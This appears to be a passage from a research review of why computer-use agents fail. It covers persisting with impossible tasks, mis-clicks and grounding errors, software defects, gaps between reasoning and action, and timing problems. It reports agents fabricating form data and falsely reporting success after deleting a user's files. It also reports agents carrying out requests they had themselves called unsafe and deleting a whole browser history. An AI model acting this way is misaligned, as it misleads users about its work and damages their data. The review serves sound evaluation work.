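In another test, a coordinating agent gave each receipt to a fresh copy of Agent S2.5 without showing it how to do the work, and the share of correct subtasks fell to 16%. This was partly because mistakes carried over from one copy to the next. In one run, a copy deleted receipts that it had already uploaded, looked for them in the wrong folder and gave up. The next copy started from the damaged form, treated its task as a simple upload and reported success.

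This result and the mixed results for Tran and colleagues' sub-goals suggest that agents often lack knowledge of how to do a task in a particular program more than they lack a general idea of the steps. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different agents, devices and tasks. The demonstration also included screenshots, which may have helped the agent find buttons as well as choose them. Neither study counted invented steps, so it is unclear how many of the corrected failures involved one.

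### Prominent buttons and familiar phrases

Wu and colleagues describe a failure in which Agent S2.5 with GPT-5 had to fill in an expense report from a set of receipts. At step 2, before opening any receipt, the agent clicked the "Upload Receipt" button. The form then needed details that the agent had not read. It made up a date at step 7 and the amount paid at step 17.

Every button the agent used in this run was real. Its first mistake was doing things in the wrong order, which is a strategic hallucination only in the broad sense. It later made up contents for the form. The case shows how an ordinary planning error can lead to invention, because once the agent had skipped the reading, it could either go back or make something up.

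According to Wu and colleagues, the agent chose the button because it was prominent and closely matched the instruction. They think the cause is "likely" the training data, in which "expense report" and "upload receipt" often appear together. Opening a receipt to read it has a weaker link to "expense report", so the agent is less likely to plan that step.

This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. They could have renamed the button, made it less prominent or moved it to a later page, and then checked whether the agent read the receipts first. The agent might instead not have known the procedure. With the human demonstration, its share of correct subtasks in the business tasks, which include expense reports, rose from 40% to 60%. Either explanation could account for the improvement, since a demonstration teaches the procedure and also draws attention away from the wrong button.

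Chen and colleagues report similar cases in which an agent used existing features but did only something close to what was asked. One agent, asked for all albums by Taylor Swift, searched for the album called *Taylor Swift*, which they describe as distraction by a similar option. Another, told to delete only the YouTube entries from a browser's history, started deleting the whole history, which they describe as neglect of a constraint.

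Some of Chen and colleagues' other examples involve invention. One agent mistook the desktop's activities window for the Chrome browser and tried to search the web in it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could use only basic mouse and keyboard actions, issued a command called OPEN_FILE_EXPLORER that was not one of them. Chen and colleagues attribute around 15% of failures to poor instruction following, a category that includes invented commands and answers in the wrong format. The agents were weak by current standards, and none completed more than 12% of the tasks.

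### Training that rewards finishing

Developers often train agents on recordings of successful runs, or reward them when they complete a task. If nearly all the training tasks are possible, an agent rarely benefits from reporting that a task can't be done. It may learn that there is always a next action to take. Given an impossible request, it would then use a button meant for something else or look for one that doesn't exist.

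Benchmarks create a similar incentive. In the original version of *OSWorld*, 30 of the 369 tasks were impossible, and an agent got credit for them only by declaring failure. An agent that never declared failure could still score almost 92%. The incentive was different for weak agents. Declaring every task impossible would have scored 8.1%, while GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model, scored 5.3% from screenshots alone. With numbered marks on the screen, GPT-4V got 16.7% of the impossible tasks right and 13.3% of the possible ones. Some agents gave up easily, so part of their success on impossible tasks was luck.

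Impossible tasks are the most direct available measure of invented plans, since an agent that keeps working on one is usually relying on something that isn't there. The measure is imperfect because the false idea comes from the user, which gives the agent some reason to believe it, and trying a few steps before giving up can be sensible.

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, gave nine models 30 desktop tasks with contradictory or impossible goals. One task called for a 20,000 GB swap partition (reserved disk space) on a 54 GB disk. Another required a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago, and some agents scrolled endlessly looking for it. On average, the models pursued such goals in 87.4% of cases. Claude Opus 4 did so least often, at 70.0%, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 reached 96.6%. The researchers had refined the tasks until they reliably produced this behaviour, so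 the rates will be higher than in ordinary use.

Huang and colleagues used a larger set of single steps on phones, which they made by altering ordinary instructions from existing datasets. Some of the new instructions contradicted themselves, such as one to click the delete button to save a file. Others conflicted with the screen, such as one to click the red button when every button was blue. The right answer was always to stop and report failure. The table gives results for five of the ten models and the effect of adding a prompt to check the instruction before acting.

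| Model | Correct action on ordinary instructions | Stops when the instruction contradicts itself (with prompt) | Stops when the screen contradicts the instruction (with prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 4.4% (50.6%) | 1.1% (48.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7% | 31.5% (58.5%) | 11.5% (42.2%) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4% | 9.4% (47.0%) | 7.4% (36.6%) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.6% | 5.2% (23.8%) | 5.0% (23.6%) |
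| AgentCPM-GUI | 84.2% | 0.2% (0.9%) | 0.2% (0.8%) |

GPT-5 performed the type of action that the original instruction called for in about three quarters of the altered cases. In most of the rest, it did something else instead of stopping, which may have been an attempt to find the missing item. The scoring is also strict, because a user who asked for the red button may well want the agent to press a blue one if it is the only button on the screen.

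Other tests give similar results. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a set of office tasks that span several programs, GPT-5.2 handled 25% of the impossible tasks correctly. UiPath's agent also scored well on them, but it did badly on the other tasks and often judged that it had not completed them. An agent can therefore score well on impossible tasks by giving up often.

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tested agents that call software tools directly instead of using a screen, and made tasks impossible by removing a tool the agent needed. The best of nine models still carried on in 23.5% of cases, and dividing the work among several agents reduced the rate to as little as 2.6%. But GPT-5.5 completed 223 of the supposedly impossible tasks, so either some of the missing tools were not essential or the scoring was too lenient.

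### Recognising an impossible task

An agent might continue with an impossible task because it can't tell that the task is impossible, or because it can tell and continues anyway. Only the second explanation fits the idea that training has taught it to prioritize finishing tasks.

The prompt's effect suggests that the model's inclination to continue is a large part of the problem. With the prompt, GPT-5 went from almost never stopping to stopping about half the time, and its accuracy on ordinary instructions did not change. The prompt told it nothing about the app, so the model must already have been able to recognise many of the conflicts. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) offers similar evidence. It used a separate model only to judge whether an instruction was possible, and tested it on 54 impossible instructions, including some that named elements missing from the screen. The best version caught 78.0%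 of them. A more cautious version caught 68.5% and wrongly rejected 3.3% of valid instructions.

Sometimes the agent notes the problem in its reasoning but proceeds anyway. Shayegani and colleagues quote Claude Sonnet 4 calling the 20,000 GB partition "both unsafe and unrealistic" and then deciding to create it because the user had asked. In another run, o4-mini wrote that a requested change to file permissions was insecure and suggested a safer setting, but applied the insecure one.

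Huang and colleagues also found signs of recognition inside open models, whose internal activity differed consistently between matched pairs of normal and altered instructions. They wrote software that detected this difference and, when it appeared, pushed the model's activity towards stopping. Combined with the prompt, the software raised the average rate of stopping in five models from 6.9% to 58.6%, while accuracy on ordinary instructions fell by less than three points. Detection helped limit that loss, since applying the push to every instruction in Qwen3-VL-8B reduced accuracy on ordinary ones from 70.8% to 46.2%.

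These experiments show that many agents can recognise an impossible task and still try to do it, but they do not show why. Huang and colleagues suggest that models built to operate screens respond less to their method because their later training puts more emphasis on producing actions. AgentCPM-GUI fits that idea, because it was the most accurate of the ten models on ordinary instructions and almost never stopped, with or without the prompt. Yet Shayegani and colleagues found the opposite across all 90 of their tasks, which also covered harmful and ambiguous requests. The Claude models and OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview, which their developers had trained for computer use, pursued bad goals less often than general models such as GPT-4.1.

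The tendency does not necessarily fade as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 showed more "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings" than earlier models, although its overall rate of misaligned behaviour was about as low as its predecessor's. Models differ in too many ways for such comparisons to isolate the effect of training. A proper test would be to train the same model twice, once with credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible and once without it.

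## Why agents press the wrong place

An agent can get every step of its plan right and still fail because a tap lands in the wrong place. It might aim for the reviews tab and hit the gap beside it, press a similar-looking tab, or tap where it expected a button but there is none. Which of these happens depends partly on how the model expresses a location.

### Coordinates, numbered lists and patches

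Many models write a location as text. Given a screenshot and the words "the search icon", a model might output "[789, 412]", one digit at a time. Anthropic trained Claude to count how many pixels the cursor has to move across and down. A wrong digit can shift the tap by one pixel or by hundreds, depending on its place in the number.

Models also give click coordinates on different scales. In *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark, Claude uses a grid 705 units wide and 1,567 high, UI-TARS uses the screenshot's actual pixels, and most other models use a scale from 0 to 1,000 in each direction. Software that reads coordinates on the wrong scale will click far from the target even if the model located it correctly.

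Other agents choose from a numbered list. A detector finds the buttons and text on the screen, or the software takes them from the accessibility tree, and each element gets a number. The model outputs "12" and the software taps the middle of element 12. The model no longer has to work out coordinates, but it can only choose elements that the detector found. It can also output the wrong number, or one that isn't on the list.

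*GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) shows that marking the possible targets on a screenshot can help a model choose the right one. The paper tested models on 994 instructions such as "click the button to the left of Save". Each is paired with an instruction that reverses the relation, so every screenshot has two candidate targets. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 30% to 87% when the two candidates were marked with numbers. The gain would be smaller in practice because a real detector would mark dozens of elements. Marks can also lower accuracy. Without them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, correctly picked the first or second item in a list 81% of the time, and adding marks lowered that by 32 percentage points.

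A third kind of model selects part of the screenshot instead of writing coordinates or choosing from a list. Vision models divide a screenshot into small squares called patches, and GUI-Actor, a model from 2025, selects among these patches. It can't write a wrong digit, but it may still press the wrong place if a patch contains parts of two small buttons or if two similar icons both look like good matches.

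Open-source agents most commonly choose where to press by writing coordinates. In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 40 applications and found that 38% mainly take coordinates straight from the model. Another 15% add a detector, text recognition or a separate grounding model. The rest rely on the accessibility tree, the structure of the web page or methods built for one task.

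### A small icon on a large screen

The screenshots in ScreenSpot-Pro, the grounding test based on professional software, measure up to 6016 by 3384 pixels. On a screen that size, a 24-by-24-pixel icon that an agent has to click would cover 0.0028% of the area. *VenusBench-GD* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smallest target covers 0.0017% of its screen.

The model may never receive the full image. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* gives the limits for the Claude 4.6 models as 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total. Anthropic's servers shrink anything larger. Here the total is the tighter limit, so each side shrinks by a factor of

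$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1{,}150{,}000}{6016 \times 3384}} \approx 0.238$$

After shrinking, the image is about 1430 by 804 pixels and the icon about 5.7 pixels wide. The icon's edge is less than 2.9 pixels from its centre, so a model that aims for the centre will miss if it is off by three pixels, or 0.2% of the image's width. On an ordinary 1920 by 1080 screen, the same icon would be about 18 pixels wide after shrinking, and the model could be off by almost nine pixels and still hit it.

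A scale from 0 to 1,000 leaves no more room for error. Each horizontal step covers about six pixels of the original screen, so being off by two steps is enough to miss the target.

*MedSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of medical software, attributes misses on tiny targets to limited visual resolution, not to a lack of understanding. But shrinking the image can lead to a wrong choice as well as a near miss, because an icon less than six pixels wide may be too blurred to tell from its neighbours. Newer models accept larger images. Claude Opus 4.7 can take one that leaves this icon about 10 pixels wide, and Anthropic's *Computer use tool* now lets the model zoom in.

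Shrinking the screenshot can also cause much larger errors. An icon at (4000, 2000) on the original screen appears at about (951, 475) in the small image. If the model gives those smaller coordinates and the software doesn't convert them, the click lands some 3,000 pixels too far left. Jahin and Parvez found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all shrink large screenshots without notice, and had to convert the coordinates in 1,297 of Claude Sonnet's 1,581 ScreenSpot-Pro records.

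### Familiar positions and matching words

Some misses seem to happen because models have partly learned where buttons usually are, not just because targets are small. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested three related 7-billion-parameter models on saved web pages, changing one thing at a time. Zooming the page out to 70% lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points, and some of the wrong clicks landed where the target had been before the zoom.

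Changing the instruction's wording mattered far more. UI-TARS-1.5 found 91.0% of targets when the instruction named them, but only 35.0% when it described them by position, as in "the button above Email". GTA1, whose training had rewarded accurate clicks, had the smallest drop, from 92.8% to 65.8%. In some failures, models clicked the words "First Name" instead of the box beneath them, or confused a spreadsheet's formula bar with the browser's search bar, since both are white rectangles near the top.

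Wang and colleagues conclude that the models are bad at spatial reasoning. Jahin and Parvez instead blame most failures on difficulty finding the elements. In their tests, 60% to 92% of answers, depending on the type of relation, landed on neither candidate element. Answers that did land on a candidate were right 82% to 90% of the time for relations such as left, above and nearest. They were close to chance only for whether something was inside a panel or hidden behind another element.

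The two results are compatible if their screens differ in difficulty. Wang and colleagues' models could find elements by name on the same pages, so their obstacle must have been the relation. Jahin and Parvez's real desktop screenshots were so hard that every model scored close to zero. Even when clicks near the target counted as correct, scores were only 6% to 23%. Scores that low for every model could also mean that coordinates were converted incorrectly, so the artificial screenshots are better evidence. On those, 60% to 76% of clicks landed on or near the target, and many errors were small misses.

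### Lookalikes and missing elements

The GUI-HalluBench benchmark measures two errors that ordinary accuracy scores combine. Zhang, Jing and colleagues call them confusion and fabricated hallucinations in *Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding*. The programme of CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference, lists the paper as *Exposing and Evaluating Hallucinations for GUI Grounding*.

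In a confusion hallucination, the model picks an element similar to the target, such as the table tennis icon when asked for tennis. In a fabricated hallucination, the target isn't on the screen, but the model gives plausible coordinates for it. In one example, the model is asked for 17 November on a calendar page that doesn't show that date.

The benchmark has 1,000 English and 1,000 Chinese examples from phones, websites and desktop programs. Each example belongs to two subsets. In the parsing subset, the model must list every icon and piece of text on the screen with its position. The score averages how many elements the model finds, how many of those it lists are real, and how well it describes them. In the hallucination subset, the model must locate one element. About 40% of these requests involve a lookalike and 60% an absent element. Three AI models proposed the lookalikes and absent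 elements, and human annotators chose among them and checked the results.

The table shows some of the scores in per cent, averaged over the two languages.

| Model | Lists what is on the screen | Finds the right element despite a lookalike | Rejects an absent element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.1 | 63.3 | 68.7 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 55.4 | 66.7 | 63.1 |
| GUI-Actor-7B | 51.8 | 63.5 | 59.7 |
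| Gemini 2.0 | 41.6 | 50.1 | 70.8 |
| JEDI-7B | 35.1 | 62.3 | 41.3 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 26.7 | 50.6 | 39.6 |
| GPT-4o | 20.2 | 46.0 | 68.4 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the best agents of late 2026. The differences between columns are more informative. GPT-4o was bad at locating elements but rejected over two thirds of the absent ones. JEDI-7B, a model built for grounding, was good at locating elements but rejected few of the absent ones. The prompt may have made fabrication more likely, because it told models to output only coordinates and didn't mention that the element might be missing.

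Zhang, Jing and colleagues argue that both errors come from misreading the structure of the screen. Models with higher parsing scores hallucinated less, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between the two averages. But parsing correlated more strongly with resisting lookalikes (0.75 in English and 0.87 in Chinese) than with rejecting absent elements (0.51 and 0.68). That makes sense, since a model could list most of a screen correctly and still not refuse when the requested element is missing.

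A correlation across so few models can't show that bad parsing causes the errors. In a more direct test, four models listed the elements before answering, which raised their average hallucination scores by only 1.5 to 2.6 points. Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B raised its score by 7 points, but the training data included examples of hallucinations as well as parsing, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from better parsing.

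### Near misses look confident

If models were less certain when they missed, software could catch bad clicks before making them. *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness* tests this. Its researchers placed uncommon icons at random on Windows wallpapers and sorted the answers of two small models, ShowUI-2B and UGround-V1-2B, into four types:

- Correct: the point is inside the target's box.
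- Biased hallucination: the point is outside the box but within a set distance of it.
- Misleading hallucination: the point is on or near another icon.
- Confusion hallucination: the point isn't near any icon.

"Confusion" here means almost the opposite of what it means in GUI-HalluBench, whose closest term is "misleading". Many of the errors were classed as "biased" and few as "confusion". ShowUI-2B's results were similar on ScreenSpot, an easier benchmark related to ScreenSpot-Pro. It hit 75.9% of targets, and about a third of its misses were within a relative distance of 0.05 from the target's box.

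To measure certainty, the researchers used logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next piece of text. They looked at the digit that mostly determines the position, such as the 7 in 0.71. Let $v_0, \dots, v_9$ be the scores of the ten digits, $p$ the digit with the highest score and $m$ that score. If $p$ is between 1 and 8, they calculate the average slope on each side of the peak, which is the total change in score divided by the number of steps:

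$$a_{\text{left}} = \frac{m - v_0}{p}, \qquad a_{\text{right}} = \frac{v_9 - m}{9-p}$$

The Peak Sharpness Score combines the slopes with the height of the peak:

$$\text{PSS} = 4.5 \cdot \frac{p\,|a_{\text{left}}| + (9-p)\,|a_{\text{right}}|}{9} \cdot m$$

If the peak is at 0 or 9, only one side exists, and the score is $2|s|m$, where $s$ is the average slope across all ten digits.

The idea is that a model hesitating between 6 and 7 has roughly located the target, while one hesitating between 1 and 7 has not. However, the formula can't tell these cases apart. Putting the two slopes into it gives

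$$\text{PSS} = m\left(m - \frac{v_0 + v_9}{2}\right)$$

The PSS depends only on the peak and the scores a model gives to the digits 0 and 9. If the model gives 7 a score of 0.8 and gives 0 and 9 scores of zero, its PSS is 0.64 whether the remaining 0.2 goes to 6 or to 1. The PSS mostly measures how strongly the model prefers its first choice.

On ScreenSpot, UGround's average PSS was 0.52 for correct answers, 0.43 for biased ones and 0.25 for all other errors. ShowUI's averages were 0.59, 0.54 and 0.40. The difference between correct and biased answers was not statistically significant, so a model that narrowly misses tends to be about as confident as one that hits. Larger errors come with less confidence on average, but the standard deviations were around 0.3, too wide for software to judge a single click reliably from its PSS. For Qwen2-VL-7B, a general model, the three averages were almost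 identical.

### Precision and ambiguity

Near misses may be less common on crowded professional screens. In *BAMI*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues examined 50 errors that TianXi-Action-7B made on ScreenSpot-Pro. For each error, they reran the model 300 times with random parts of the screenshot covered and mapped where its answers clustered. A cluster just beside the target suggests that the model located the target imprecisely, while clusters on several elements suggest that it did not clearly favor one.

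They attributed 27 errors (54%) to ambiguity bias, in which similar regions or misleading words distract the model, and ten (20%) to precision bias, in which the model finds the target but is consistently off. In seven (14%), the model didn't recognise what it was looking for, and six fitted no category.

They trace both biases to the way models write numbers. Suppose the correct coordinate is 789. The answer 189 has one wrong digit but is 600 pixels off, while 801 has three wrong digits but is 12 pixels off. Standard training rewards matching digits regardless of how far off the answer is, so the model may prefer 189.

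This could explain why some answers are wildly wrong, but not why they land on lookalikes. A wrong first digit would move the tap to a mostly arbitrary part of the screen. The explanation for precision bias has a similar gap. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out that whole numbers limit a model to one-pixel precision, but the errors they want to correct can reach tens or hundreds of pixels.

The corrections need no new training. To improve precision, the software crops the image around the model's first answer and asks the model again. To resolve ambiguity, it collects two or three candidate answers and has another model, GPT-5, choose between them. TianXi-Action-7B's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 55.2% with cropping, to 54.3% with candidate selection, and to 57.8% with both.

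Ambiguity accounted for more than half of the sampled errors, but the remedy for it corrected fewer errors than the remedy for precision. Together, the two remedies corrected about an eighth of all errors. A remedy can fail even when the diagnosis is correct, and these two overlap because cropping also makes similar icons easier to tell apart. GPT-5 also contributes knowledge that the smaller model lacks. When a small local model replaced GPT-5, accuracy was 56.2%.

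### Faults between the model and the screen

Sometimes the model gives the right location and the software presses somewhere else. Shao and colleagues studied the code that captures the screen, turns the model's answers into taps and reports the results. They confirmed 99 defects from user reports, then found the same mistakes in the other applications, bringing the total to 335 failures. That total reflects how widely the mistakes recur across applications, not how often users encounter them.

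Of these failures, 88 arose in observing the screen and locating elements, 104 in deciding whether and how to continue, 82 in carrying out actions and 61 in reporting what happened. In 119 cases the software did the wrong thing without crashing or showing an error.

Several defects led to clicks in the wrong place. In UI-TARS-desktop, the model located the send button in WhatsApp, but the agent's transparent status window covered it and received the click. Clevrr-Computer always gave its model a screen size of 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever the real size. Two parts of UI-TARS-desktop rounded numbers differently, so 2.5 became 3 in one and 2 in the other. A one-pixel difference rarely matters, but it can cause a miss at the edge of a tiny icon.

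AppAgent, which operates phones from a numbered list of screen elements, tried to tap element 70 on a screen where the detector had found 66, and the program crashed. Shao and colleagues call this a "phantom target" and blame the software for not checking that the element existed. They class it as an observation hallucination, a category that also includes false reports of success and that they found in 13 of the 40 applications. In a "target grounding error", which they found in 15 applications, the target is valid, but the software attaches it to the wrong location or rejects it.

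The case doesn't show why the model wrote 70. It may have given the wrong number for a real button, or a number for a button that wasn't there. The list made the mistake detectable. If AppAgent had used coordinates, it could have tapped any point on the screen without triggering an error.

Shao and colleagues also wrote a program that scans an application's code for missing checks. It found 86 of 112 known defects in 20 other applications and raised 64 false alarms. It did less well on target grounding errors because the relevant checks are often spread across several parts of the code.

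### Invented buttons and invented locations

When an agent gives coordinates for an element that isn't on the screen, the mistake could be a grounding error or a small version of an invented plan. It is not a grounding error under the strict definition from Choi and colleagues, which requires the agent to intend a correct target that is visible on the screen. An oracle that pressed exactly what the planner described would also fail, because the element isn't there.

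The error also doesn't seem to come from bad aim, because models with better aim don't always make it less often. Zhou, Huang and colleagues gave models 900 instructions for elements that weren't on the screen and told them to answer [-1, -1] if a task was impossible. Holo1.5-72B, the most accurate model on the basic grounding tasks at 85.2%, rejected none of the 900. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 75.8% on the basic tasks and rejected 78.1%. Of the 18 models built for operating screens, 13 rejected none of them.

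Some of those zeros may come from the scoring, which accepted a refusal only in the prescribed format. UI-TARS-7B scored zero here but rejected about 40% of requests for absent elements in GUI-HalluBench, which also counted refusals in ordinary words. A model trained to answer every request with coordinates may be unable to respond any other way, even if it detects that the element is missing.

Developers sometimes prompt a model to guess. *T2T Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that turns video tutorials into training data for agents. The prompt for its first attempt at locating an element lets the model report that the element is absent, but tells it to prefer a best guess if any match is plausible. A more cautious second pass explicitly lets the model report an absence instead of guessing from the usual layout. How often the same model fabricates a location could therefore depend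 on the prompt.

A fabricated location differs from an invented plan because in these tests the false element comes from the instruction, and the model's mistake is to accept it, much as agents accept impossible tasks. It also differs from bad aim, though the terminology makes this easy to miss. Wang and colleagues use "location hallucination" for a model that names an existing element correctly but makes up its coordinates, which is a grounding error even in the strict sense.

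When a plan calls for a button that doesn't exist, the grounding model may return a location anyway. For example, a planner can call for a "Send to Notes" button that isn't on the screen, and the agent taps "Share". If the grounding model had reported the button missing, the planner could have revised its plan.

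## Failures that fit neither description

The two counterfactual tests, which swap in either a perfect executor or a correct next step, work well when an agent invents a button or tries to click a real one and misses. But an agent can also misread the screen, or click where a button was before it moved. The tests usually still label such a step, though the label may be of little use in working out what went wrong.

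### Misreading the screen

Choi and colleagues use "visual state misunderstanding" for cases in which an agent misreads the screen, for example by treating a closed menu as open. Suppose the ramen agent misreads the filter menu in the maps app as open and plans to tap "Highest rated" inside it. An oracle could not carry out this step because the option is not on the screen, while a correct next step, "open the filter menu", would succeed. This counts as a planning error under the tests. But the plan made sense for the screen as the agent had misread it, so better planning would not have helped. Isolating the fault requires a third replacement, which gives the agent a correct account of the screen and lets it plan for itself. Jin and colleagues include a category for misjudged screens in their taxonomy and let labellers give some of these errors a second label.

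*Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment close to this third replacement. Many agents receive a screenshot together with a text description of the page, and the two can disagree if the page updates after the software has read the text. The researchers took real web pages and changed one element's text in the description but not in the screenshot. In one case, the highlighted control read "Reservations" on the screen and "Budget Truck" in the description. Their main measure, the perception-fusion gap, is how often a model that answers correctly from the screenshot alone switches to the false value when it also has the description.

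A model can read the screen correctly and still act on a wrong belief about it. The seven models read 85% to 93% of the 120 web examples correctly from the screenshot, yet their gaps ranged from 30% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 75% for InternVL3-8B, with GPT-5.4 at 51%. People who saw both sources followed the false text 3% of the time. Another 42 examples came from live websites where the text had gone out of date, as happens with clocks and price tickers. Four open models followed the old text in 38% to 88% of these.

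The same false text can also cause an error that counts as a grounding error under the tests. In another experiment, the instruction named the element to click, so the models did not need to plan. Three general models that chose from a list of elements clicked the falsely labelled one in at least 80% of cases. An oracle looking at the screen would have clicked the right one. UGround and Aguvis, two models that output coordinates, followed the false text in at most 7% of cases.

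### Commands hidden behind other actions

In one case of hidden operation blindness described by Choi and colleagues, an agent had to add the "dissolve" transition to the first slide of a LibreOffice presentation. It understood the goal, but the transition settings were behind an icon in the right sidebar. The agent opened the Slide menu instead and clicked where it guessed the command would be.

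This counts as a planning error under the tests, because an oracle would have clicked in the same place and the instruction "click the transition icon in the sidebar" would have fixed the step. But that instruction supplies the knowledge the agent lacked, so the second test can't distinguish an agent that doesn't know the route from one that knows it but reasons badly.

Misread screens and hidden-command failures both tend to be counted as planning errors, but the same change can affect them differently. When Choi and colleagues gave an agent full screenshots from earlier runs, the share of tasks with misread screens fell and the share with hidden-command failures rose. A single count of planning errors might not have shown either effect.

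### Accurate clicks on the wrong element

*A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the term "semantic error" for cases where an agent clicks exactly where it intends to but has misunderstood a word or icon, such as clicking "Sign Up" instead of "Log In". The paper has a separate category for clicks with the right intention but imprecise coordinates.

The label depends on how detailed the plan was, as with the star icon in the ramen task. It is a planning error if the planner asked for "Sign Up" and an executor error if the planner wrote only "go to the login page". Shao and colleagues describe an agent that confused taskbar icons with browser launchers. They call this a target grounding error because the agent went wrong in matching a request to an element.

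With a single model, the best evidence of what it meant to press is usually the reasoning it wrote before it acted.

### When the reasoning and the action disagree

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, tested how well phone agents' reasoning matches their actions. For each recorded step, another model, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, read the agent's reasoning, the screenshot and any history, and output the action the reasoning implied. The researchers compared the implied action and the agent's actual action with the recorded correct action.

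Let $c_n$ be the reasoning at step $n$, $f(c_n)$ the action it implies, $a_n$ the action the agent took and $a_n^*$ the correct action. A step has an execution gap (EG) if the reasoning implies the correct action but the agent does something else. It has a reasoning gap (RG) if the agent acts correctly but its reasoning implies something else. Over $N$ steps, the rates are

$$\text{EG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(c_n) = a_n^*,\ a_n \neq a_n^*\}$$

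$$\text{RG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(c_n) \neq a_n^*,\ a_n = a_n^*\}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the conditions in braces hold and 0 otherwise. In the remaining steps, the reasoning and the action are both right or both wrong.

The table gives each model's execution gap, followed by its reasoning gap, as percentages of all steps. Like AndroidControl, AITZ and CAGUI are collections of recorded phone tasks, and CAGUI uses Chinese apps. SFT and DPO are two ways of training the same model.

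| Model | AITZ | CAGUI | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 3.5 / 9.4 | 2.3 / 8.1 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 7.7 / 9.4 | 9.1 / 2.6 | 9.2 / 2.5 |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 8.5 / 10.6 | 10.4 / 2.4 | 9.2 / 2.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 11.9 / 4.7 | 15.3 / 2.1 | 5.5 / 5.4 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 10.3 / 5.1 | 21.8 / 2.9 | 12.3 / 4.7 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 12.2 / 5.8 | 18.3 / 2.6 | 10.4 / 6.2 |

The execution gap was the larger of the two in 14 of the 18 combinations. When an action was wrong, the reasoning still implied the correct one in 15% to 56% of cases. Dong, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is turning correct reasoning into a precise action.

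The method limits how reliable these numbers are. It uses AgentCPM-GUI-8B as a substitute executor, so the study resembles the first counterfactual test with an imperfect executor in place of the oracle. If an agent's reasoning is vague, the substitute may still find the right button on its own, and the step then counts as an execution gap. This could inflate the gaps on CAGUI, since AgentCPM-GUI-8B was trained on Chinese apps. Its judgments of whether the reasoning was right matched human judgments in 77% to 94% of cases, excluding cases that the annotators disagreed about or could not decide. It therefore made mistakes about as often as the gaps themselves occurred.

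Some gaps also come from strict scoring. In the paper's example of a reasoning gap, the agent wrote that it would click the back button in the top left corner, then used the phone's back command, which was the recorded answer. The two actions would often have the same effect.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Dong, Zhou and colleagues tested UI-TARS with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters on AndroidControl and report that the execution and reasoning gaps both shrank as the model grew. They put the execution gap of the largest models above 10%, but their table lists about 9% for the 7-billion-parameter versions on the same benchmark, which is inconsistent with a gap that shrinks with size. When GUI-Owl grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters, its execution gap fell on two of three benchmarks and rose on the third, AITZ, while its reasoning gap rose on two of the three.

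Studies that use the strict definition of a grounding error infer the agent's intended target from its reasoning, but its action may not follow from that reasoning. If the model writes that it will tap the reviews tab and then taps the middle of "Directions", it may have aimed badly, or it may have chosen "Directions" despite its reasoning. A tap just outside the reviews tab is much better evidence of bad aim, so a labeller needs to know where the tap landed as well as what the model wrote.

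Written reasoning still carries some information. Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 what it believed in 120 cases where the screenshot and the text disagreed. The model clicked the wrong element in 65% of the cases where its stated belief followed the false text, and in 26% of those where its stated belief matched the screenshot.

### Screens that change before the click

When an agent clicks, the screenshot it is acting on is several seconds old. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, a 2026 paper on attacks that exploit this delay, reports an average of 6.51 seconds from screenshot to action for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks.

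Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, studied the problem with small tasks such as clicking a moving balloon. The agent finds the balloon correctly in the screenshot, but the balloon moves before the click arrives. A better description of the next step would not help. An oracle working from the same screenshot with the same delay would also miss, but one that could see the live screen would hit the balloon. The click therefore counts as a grounding error only if the oracle gets information the agent did not have, and Jin and colleagues rule out that comparison.

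In another of their tasks, a trading signal reverses while the agent is thinking. If the agent carries out its original decision, it presses the button it intended to, but that button is now the wrong one. This counts as a planning error in the tests, although the same delay causes it.

Chen and Wang distinguish four ways for timing to ruin a step:

- Missed: the relevant information disappears before the agent observes it.
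- Stale: newer information is available before the agent commits to an action, but the agent uses an older screenshot.
- Invalidated: the action is right when the agent commits to it and wrong when the application receives it.
- Late: the action arrives after the opportunity has closed.

To test whether timing causes the failures, they run a task under three conditions. "Paused" freezes the task while the agent works. "Replay" shows the agent a changing screen but keeps the chance to respond open. "Live" lets the screen change and the chance to respond pass. One agent with a separate planner and grounding model succeeded in 96% of runs in Replay and 29% in Live, so changing images alone do not explain its failures in Live. In the balloon task, software that moved the pending click to the balloon's latest observed position raised success from 0% to 100% without speeding up the model.

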